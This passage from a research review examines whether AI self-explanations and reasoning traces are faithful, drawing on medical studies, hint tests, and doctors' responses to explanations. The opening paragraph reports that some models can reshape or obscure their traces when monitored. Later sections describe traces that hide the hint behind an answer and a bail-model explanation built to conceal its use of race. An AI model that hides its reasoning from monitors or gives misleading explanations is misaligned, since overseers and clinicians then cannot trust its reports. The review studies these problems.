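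Davies and Bearman also report on controllability, a model's ability to reshape or obscure its trace when it knows someone is monitoring it. OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for trace length. A model would probably need this ability to hide its reasons deliberately, though a model that has it may not use it to mislead.

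### A test of clinical explanations

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the clinical facts in a self-explanation matter to the answer. They gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer, explained its reasoning and listed up to five clinical concepts as key factors. The researchers removed one of these concepts from the question and asked again, then repeated this for each of the others. A model's score on a question is

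score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. Anatomical concepts changed it most often (31.8%) and symptoms least often (19.2%). The average score was higher when the original answer was wrong (0.398) than when it was correct (0.212). This was true of all six models, although for OpenBioLLM, the least accurate, the difference could have been due to chance.

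Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times. The more consistently a model answered, the lower its score tended to be (correlation of −0.466). They conclude that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language, and that neither accuracy nor consistency shows that its reasons are sound.

In the worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large blood vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium early in the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini was asked what further tests would most likely find, and it chose option A, low parathyroid hormone. Its stated reason was suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome deletion that can cause all of these problems. The explanation cited five concepts.

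| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Verdict of Bolla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Cited but unused |
| Heart defect | Changed to B, a sign of blocked bowel | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Cited but unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts post-hoc rationalisations.

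### Does an unchanged answer mean an unused concept?

The newborn case can be read in other ways. Without the jaw and the cleft palate, the heart defect still points to DiGeorge syndrome, so the model could have used all three and kept its answer. The mother's history may have counted against option A, since lithium in pregnancy is associated with a defect of the heart's tricuspid valve, the subject of option D. If the model weighed this evidence and rejected it, removing it would give the model even less reason to change its answer.

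The results for DiGeorge syndrome and the parathyroid glands are hard to interpret for a different reason. The model inferred both from a case description that mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the description.

Redundant evidence could also produce the gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives option A one point for each of five cited concepts, and the next-best option has 3 points. Removing any one concept leaves A ahead by 4 to 3, so the score is 0. If the next-best option has 4.5 points, removing any one concept reverses the order, and the score is 1. The model used the five concepts in the same way both times, so the scores differ only because the second decision was closer. Models' wrong answers are probably closer decisions on average.

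The study's other results fit this reading. Scores were higher on questions that more of the models got wrong. MiniMax, for example, averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Scores were also higher for answers that varied between repetitions, which would be expected if small changes can alter a model's answer when it is uncertain.

Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its medical content. Their two experiments let readers compare the effect of harmless rewording with the effect of removing a cited concept.

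| Model | Correct answers | Removals that changed the answer | Rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had labeled important. Some concepts may therefore have been classed as "causal" because the model's answers are generally unstable. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer to the newborn question after one of the three rewordings, even though that rewording kept every clinical detail. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole text, while removal alters only part of it.

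A model's answer may also stay the same because the model draws on stored knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can still judge the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment. A medical model might infer a missing finding from the rest of the case, so an unchanged answer would not show that it had ignored the finding when it was present. But if the model had memorised the exam question, the concepts it cited would have played no part in its answer. The removal test cannot distinguish inference from memorisation.

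A similar pattern appears when researchers remove steps from a reasoning trace. Angdembay and colleagues examined a benchmark of traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 when the trace was labelled faithful and 0.405 when it was labelled a justification after the fact. The researchers suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step. If this also holds for missing clinical facts, a low score on a correct answer could be a sign of competence.

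It is also doubtful that correct answers generally come with less faithful explanations. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured whether each step in a reasoning trace depends on the earlier steps that logically support it. Unfaithfulness in this sense was only weakly or inconsistently linked to correctness on mathematical and multi-step questions.

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues and stored knowledge can distort their score, and they recommend removing several concepts at once. It would also help to remove details that the model did not cite and check whether they matter less than the cited ones. The six models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and several fairly small open models, are much less capable than systems such as GPT-6 Astra, so the exact percentages may not apply to such systems.

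The study still gives doctors a reason for caution. For most of the concepts these models cited, leaving out the concept would not have changed the answer. Yet a doctor who reads "low parathyroid hormone, because of the facial features and the heart defect" may assume that the answer would have been different without the facial features.

### What do the tests of reasoning traces measure?

Researchers disagree about the hint test too. Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete, as any short explanation is, without being unfaithful, because the steps it does include may be real. They gave three small models hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. At least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint, yet many of these traces passed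 other tests. In many settings, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting it did so in up to 60%.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write 128 traces for each question, to see whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 mentioned it was close to 0.9. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was a mark next to the correct option or a line of hidden data. They take the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that the traces were incomplete.

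The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its traces, and the rate is the same for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally reads one trace, and 87% of the time it would not mention the professor. The difference between an unfaithful trace and an incomplete one matters little to a doctor if the missing reason decided the answer. It matters more to developers, because a model trained only to mention hints might learn to do that without describing the rest of its reasoning any better.

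If the tests measured the same quality, improving a model on one of them should improve it on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this with three small models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They scored several traces for each question with one test, trained the model on the best ones, and measured it again with the other tests.

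Among the four tests that edit the trace, training on one raised the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training on the inserted-mistake test lowered scores on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model does well on the rewording test by keeping its answer and on the others by changing it. Gains carried over more reliably from a test that makes the model forget the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. That test covers only knowledge that the trace mentions, so it would miss an undisclosed hint.

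A hint test can reveal that a model justified its answer after the fact, editing the trace can reveal that its words do not affect the answer, and rewording the trace can reveal hidden information. Davies and Bearman recommend reporting several tests because none of these detects all three problems.

Angdembay and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning traces are hardest to detect when the model's answer is wrong. In their benchmark, 69% of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers. Labeling traces unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong scored 0.696 (guessing scores 0.5), and none of the automatic measures clearly did better. The best measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on correct answers, but none was detectably better than guessing on wrong ones. A language model that judged the traces did better, but its score also dropped, from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

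These scores depend on labels from people who judged faithfulness by reading the traces. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this impossible, and Sun and colleagues share their objection. The language model's judgements may have matched the annotators' partly because both reflected how odd a trace looked. The step-removal measure rated unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones, and this finding does not rest on the annotators alone, because the measure did the same on traces that the researchers knew to depend on a hint. In one of these, Llama 3.1 had first answered a maths question with E, but after a hint towards B it wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the hint.

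Some researchers look inside the model as well as at its outputs. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing a trace, then switched those features off. This made the answer much less likely, while switching off the same number of other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two sets of active features poorly predicted how much the shared features affected the answer. Some features that drove the answer had no counterpart in the text of the trace, so even a trace that draws on the right concepts can leave important ones out.

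### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues think researchers should also ask whether self-explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They propose treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could argue for different conclusions, which might raise possibilities the doctor had missed.

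A doctor can check a language model's written argument without knowing how the model produced it. If the model writes that crackles and fever suggest pneumonia, the doctor can listen to the patient's chest, take their temperature and consider what else might cause both.

Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless require faithfulness, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This seems to conflict with their advice to value explanations as arguments and not as accounts of the model's reasoning. The two positions are easier to reconcile if faithfulness is required only for some actions. A doctor who orders a blood test, like the judge who only checks something in the file, does not need a faithful explanation, but someone who audits the model or contests its decision does.

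Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using language models to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language. An attribution method might show that the pneumonia classifier depends on the word "portable", and a language model could explain to the doctor what that means. The language model could introduce errors, for instance by inventing a medical reason for the word's importance, so the researchers want a verification step before anyone relies on the explanation.

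## How experts respond to explanations

To test whether explanations help experts make better decisions, researchers typically show doctors or other professionals a model's advice with or without an explanation. They record whether participants trust the model, how often they decide correctly, and how often they follow wrong advice (over-reliance). Such experiments are much rarer than new explanation methods. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three of the 37 measured the effect on people's performance or confidence.

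### Trust in the model

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people pay attention to faithfulness when they know how faithful an explanation is. The researchers asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to advise an organisation on which models to use. Each explanation consisted of a heat map, which highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and a faithfulness score that was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). After learning what the score meant, participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

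One task was to tell pneumonia from a pneumothorax on chest X-rays, which doctors know how to do and students do not. Another was to tell male monarch butterflies from females, which Han and colleagues taught the students but not the doctors, so the students were the experts. For a third task, with two butterfly species, they taught both groups.

The doctors rated X-ray models with medically sensible heat maps higher than those with odd maps, by 1.11 points when faithfulness scores were low and 1.81 points when they were high. A map with a score of 0.05 shows almost nothing about the model, so a careful reader would ignore what it highlights. The students showed a similar pattern once they knew about butterflies, with gaps of 1.05 points for low scores and 1.5 points for high scores, which suggests that the cause is knowledge of the subject rather than something peculiar to medicine.

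The doctors may still have given the score some weight. When the map looked sensible, a high score raised their rating by 0.82 points. That result (p = 0.0026) would be significant on its own, but not after correcting for the study's 36 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0014. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four relevant tests supports this, and the laypeople in it were doctors judging butterflies.

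The models, maps and scores were all invented, and the researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate. The analysis of experts also left out anyone who misclassified any of the four images in a task. A doctor in a clinic would usually have no faithfulness score.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied readers who had only the explanation to judge by. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they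 would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail record and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail record and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

All three explanations were of the same model and reproduced at least 97% of its decisions, so all three would have passed a narrow test of fidelity. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each version had only about ten readers, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to small samples alone.

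This experiment is the closest to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge, though the participants were students deciding whether to deploy a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the remaining six students explore the model through several explanations they chose themselves, and only one of the six trusted the model.

### Advice that is right and advice that is wrong

A doctor can distrust a model in general and still follow it on a particular patient. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had 85 doctors and medical students read 80 chest X-rays each. They had training in reading X-rays, but most were not radiologists. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a short written explanation added and 20 with both.

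Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation of wrong advice can still be rated highly, for example if it describes a real shadow on the film but attributes it to the wrong disease. When the advice was wrong and the written explanation had a fairly high rating, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation.

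Written explanations made participants more likely to agree with the model. They agreed 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Accuracy with text was 6.6 percentage points higher than with heat maps when the advice was right but poorly explained, and 6.2 points lower when the advice was wrong. Averaged over all films, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays.

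Participants also ranked the written explanations highest. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same classifier made both sets of suggestions. Their preferences were therefore a poor guide to which display helped them. Showing the heat map with the text reduced the harm from wrong advice, and accuracy in those cases was 7.3 points higher than with text alone.

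In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 diagnostic cases each, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

The effect on average accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, g the gain from explanations in those cases and l the loss in the others, then

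net effect = p·g − (1 − p)·l

For the medical students, the net effect is 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or about 1.9 points. The paper gives 3.2 points, which is the first term alone, without the loss subtracted. The net effect is positive whenever p is greater than l / (g + l), which is 52% here. If the model is right more often than that, explanations can improve average accuracy just by making people follow it more, even if nobody gets better at recognising its mistakes. In terms of Jin and colleagues' theorems, Fr and Fw would both rise.

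The average also gives every mistake equal weight. If the model's errors were mostly missed cancers, and explanations helped mostly with harmless rashes, a gain of 1.9 points could leave patients worse off.

### Laypeople and physicians in dermatology

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) compared laypeople with physicians. In one experiment, 623 laypeople looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's twelve images. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

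| Change in laypeople's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, laypeople who read the explanations still gained 2.9 points more overall. The explanations rarely described symptoms that were absent, but more often applied vague criteria, such as asymmetry, to features that were only partly present. People without medical training could hardly check this.

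In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a photograph. Written explanations did not make them more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence better match whether they were correct.

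Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient because, unlike the laypeople, they benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. The task may explain part of this difference. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further. The researchers caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable. In both, wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own decision.

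### Citations as explanations

Language models can also support an answer by citing documents. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered first alone and then with the answer and sources from a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

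The physicians also judged whether each source supported the system's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the system | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

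Apparent support was generally a useful signal. On questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Jin and colleagues want plausibility to work this way. The signal was harmful in the exceptions, where a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined both to see support and to switch answers, so the table does not show that the citations caused the whole difference. The lower row also includes only 48 decisions. Because every assisted answer came with sources, the experiment cannot show whether physicians would have done better or worse with the answer alone.

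*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors (2026)* summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Citations and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less over-reliance. These results are compatible because a source lets readers check the answer, which protects them when the source plainly fails to support it.

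Checking takes effort, which may be why many explanations do not prevent over-reliance. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes maze experiments in which Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations would matter more if they took less mental effort to check. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to verify. A claim that a mole looks asymmetrical is harder to verify than a highlighted route through a maze.

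### Can heat maps reveal a biased model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians do better when they can see that a model relied on the wrong information, as they should if implausible explanations work as warnings. The study's 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They also saw AI predictions, some from standard models and others from models with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

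| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. With a biased model, those who saw heat maps were right 2.3 percentage points more often than those who did not, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made no difference. Most clinicians did not reject the biased models' predictions, even though the maps highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis.

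This weakens Agarwal and colleagues' case for implausible explanations as a safeguard, at least for heat maps and readers without special training. DeGrave and colleagues did notice that their COVID-19 networks were using side markers, but they were auditing the networks and could swap the markers to confirm their suspicion. A clinician with one patient and one map can't audit the network or swap the markers. The experiment does not show that clearer explanations would also fail. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" might have been harder to overlook than a patch of colour.

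### Radiologists who read reasoning traces

Radiologists did better with written reasoning in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step reasoning trace.

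The group with traces was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The groups that saw the other two formats were not significantly more accurate than the group without AI.

But GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it wrote a trace, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists who read traces therefore received one more correct diagnosis, which could have raised their accuracy by up to 5 points if all of them followed it and would otherwise have been wrong. That would be a large part of the 7.2-point advantage, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning and how much from getting better advice.

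Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of its correctness. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the traces kept their advantage, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those with a diagnosis alone (p = 0.016). When they compared the groups only on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

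| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, all cases | Radiologists' accuracy, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | 77.6% |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 89.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first), 80% (any of five) | 2.5 points | 95.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 94.0% |

The ranked list was the worst form of assistance overall but the best on the matched cases. Its poor overall result may therefore have more to do with what GPT-4 put at the top of the list than with how radiologists read lists. Spitzer and colleagues object that matching discards the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Their objection is a fair reason not to treat the matched result, which rests on fewer cases, as proof of no effect. But the discarded cases are also those in which some radiologists received better advice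 than others.

The experiment gives good evidence that a hospital using this version of GPT-4 would have done better to ask for a reasoning trace. It gives weaker evidence that the reasoning itself helped. To test that, researchers could generate one trace per case, then show half the radiologists the whole trace and the other half only its final diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues think traces helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with a trace, and 63.3% and 80.0% of the time with the ranked list. With a diagnosis and a brief explanation, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Traces were mainly associated with more agreement when GPT-4 was right, and radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more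 often when the trace contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%).

GPT-4 working alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups. It was an early-2024 version. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the balance between gains from correct advice and losses from wrong advice may have changed.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

Other experiments that compare explanations with bare predictions had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy (2024)*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the gain did not vary with experience. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction,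 and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The maps may have shown the neurosurgeons little that they could not already see on the scans.

People can become more accurate by judging better or by agreeing more often with a model that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)* separates the two. Its participants received advice that was right 75% of the time, with or without explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input. Reliance counted as appropriate when people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The share of trials with appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with neither feature to 66.9% with both. Almost all of the increase came from following right advice more often, and the researchers detected no change in how often people overrode wrong advice.

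Overall, participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They could tell the two apart a little, but the explanations did not make them noticeably better at it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar result among people screening entries for a social impact competition. They made better decisions with AI recommendations that came without explanations, while written explanations made them follow the recommendations more without improving their decisions.

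Some experiments cannot show whether experts evaluated the AI's advice or simply agreed with it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who followed it blindly would have scored perfectly. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

### What the experiments varied

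Most of these experiments are about the effects of plausible explanations. Few of them varied faithfulness.

| Experiment | What differed between conditions | Was faithfulness varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Right or wrong advice, type of explanation, its medical correctness | No |
| Khanna and colleagues | Right or wrong advice, explanation or none | No |
| Xu and colleagues (dermatology) | Right or wrong advice, type of explanation, order of decisions | No |
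| Spitzer and colleagues | Format of the output | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard or biased model, heat map or none | No |
| Han and colleagues | Match with expert knowledge, stated faithfulness score | Yes, as a number shown to participants |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Factors that the explanation included | Yes, by leaving out race and gender |

Kayser and colleagues explicitly distinguish the medical correctness they measured from faithfulness. Their model chose its finding first and then wrote a text to go with it, so the text could not have influenced the finding. In the dermatology experiments, one network made the predictions and a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. Those explanations could describe the skin accurately, but they did not report how the network had reached its prediction. Neither study therefore shows that faithful explanations mislead doctors, or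 that unfaithful ones mislead them more than faithful ones would.

Varying faithfulness is difficult. The two invented pneumonia classifiers can give a clinician the same prediction and explanation, "fever, crackles", so faithfulness cannot affect the clinician's response to a single case.

The faithfulness of explanations can make a difference over many cases. Researchers could show one group of clinicians faithful explanations of the classifier that relies on "portable", and another group plausible explanations of the same predictions. The first group would repeatedly see the word "portable" and might learn to distrust the classifier when a patient was X-rayed in bed but had no signs of pneumonia. Researchers could then compare how often each group rejected wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit is far from certain.

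*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a design that comes close to isolating the effect of faithfulness. In ten cases, researchers gave clinicians the model's recommended insulin dose with a faulty explanation, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. The clinicians did not know about the change. The advice stayed the same, but the explanation no longer reflected how the model reached it. However, experts also checked that none of the shuffled items matched a plausible clinical situation, so the faulty explanations were less plausible as well as less faithful. If clinicians responded differently to them, either difference could be the reason.

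### Validated performance instead of explanations

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against relying on explanations in patient care. In the researchers' view, doctors cannot use current methods to determine whether a particular prediction is sound. A heat map can show which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not which feature of that part did, and people tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. The researchers recommend thoroughly validating models instead, on patients from the developer's own data and from elsewhere.

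They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because many trials have shown that it is safe and effective, even though scientists only partly understand how it works. The authors do see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models, where specialists can look for patterns across many cases.

Advice for clinicians on whether to trust an AI tool sometimes leaves out how the model reaches its output. For example, none of the seven questions listed in *From Algorithm to Bedside* covers this. They include whether the developers studied similar patients, what they compared the tool with and who is accountable when it fails.

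Breast cancer screening provides an example of such evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%, without an increase in cancers found between screenings. These results do not depend on anyone being able to explain how the model recognises a tumour.

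One reply is that validation can miss faults that explanations help to reveal, such as the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited. Ghassemi and colleagues could answer that they accept explanations in audits. The disagreement is then mainly about whether the treating doctor should also see explanations.

A second objection, from Sánchez, is that a model's accuracy does not establish that clinicians will do better with it. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez therefore wants researchers to validate models by measuring how clinicians perform with and without AI. Even a good result may not last. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in the bowel in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards.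 The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes could have contributed.

Others accept the criticism of post-hoc explanations but conclude, like Rudin, that developers should use readable models where they are available. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* notes their argument that post-hoc explanations give a false sense of security in high-stakes settings. On this view, a readable model still needs validation as much as any other model.

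Doctors also have to decide about individual patients, but a trial gives an average over the patients who took part, and someone with an unusual combination of illnesses may be unlike any of them. An explanation could show the doctor that the model relied on something irrelevant to that patient. But in experiments so far, explanations have seldom helped doctors spot wrong predictions, so this possibility is more a reason to develop better explanations than to trust current ones.

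Khanna and colleagues propose a compromise in which doctors see explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a set threshold. They estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing explanations. The policy would limit the damage from persuasive explanations of wrong advice, provided the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. But it would also withhold explanations when the AI is uncertain, which is when doctors have the most reason to want them.

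A hospital could also validate the explanation in the same way, as part of the product, by comparing clinicians who see it with clinicians who see only the prediction. This would show whether the explanation helps, but not whether it is faithful, since even Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights could pass this test. That may be enough for a hospital that wants only more accurate diagnoses, but not for the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, who wanted to know whether the bail model used race.

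## Methods that aim to meet both standards

If a model and an expert rely on different evidence, no explanation of that model can fully satisfy both standards. Some researchers therefore change the model along with its explanations, or build models simple enough to read. Others work on the explanations instead, checking written ones claim by claim or training language models to give explanations that match their behaviour.

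### Training a model together with its explanations

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained two networks at once. A task model makes the prediction, and an extractor scores every word of the input and highlights the highest-scoring ones. Training adjusts both networks to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_task + α_c·L_comp + α_s·L_suff + α_p·L_plaus

L_task is high when the prediction is wrong, and L_plaus is high when the extractor's scores disagree with the words people marked. L_comp and L_suff are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency suited to training. The weights α_c, α_s and α_p set how much each term counts.

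Let CE = −log p, where p is the probability that the task model gives to the correct label. For an input x and highlighted words R,

L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x \ R)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(R) − CE(x)) + m_s

The margins m_c and m_s keep both terms from falling below zero. Without them, training could lower the loss indefinitely by worsening the model's predictions on text with the highlighted words removed.

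The invented classifier relies on "portable". For a patient who does have pneumonia, with margins of 1, L_comp and L_suff sum to 2.90 for explanation A ("fever, crackles") and 1.26 for explanation B ("portable"), but L_plaus is lower for A. Training could reduce this conflict by highlighting "portable" or by making the classifier depend on "fever" and "crackles".

In UNIREX's default design, the faithfulness terms adjust only the task model, because gradients cannot pass through the all-or-nothing step of picking the top few words. The plausibility term adjusts the extractor. The extractor therefore learns to imitate people's highlights, and the task model learns to use whatever the extractor highlights. In a variant where the two networks share the layers that read the text, all the terms adjust those layers.

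Chan and colleagues tested several sources of highlights on sentences from film reviews. For every row below, they also trained the task model to depend on the highlighted words.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people's markings (out of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor, separate network | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8% |
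| Trained extractor, shared layers | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0% |
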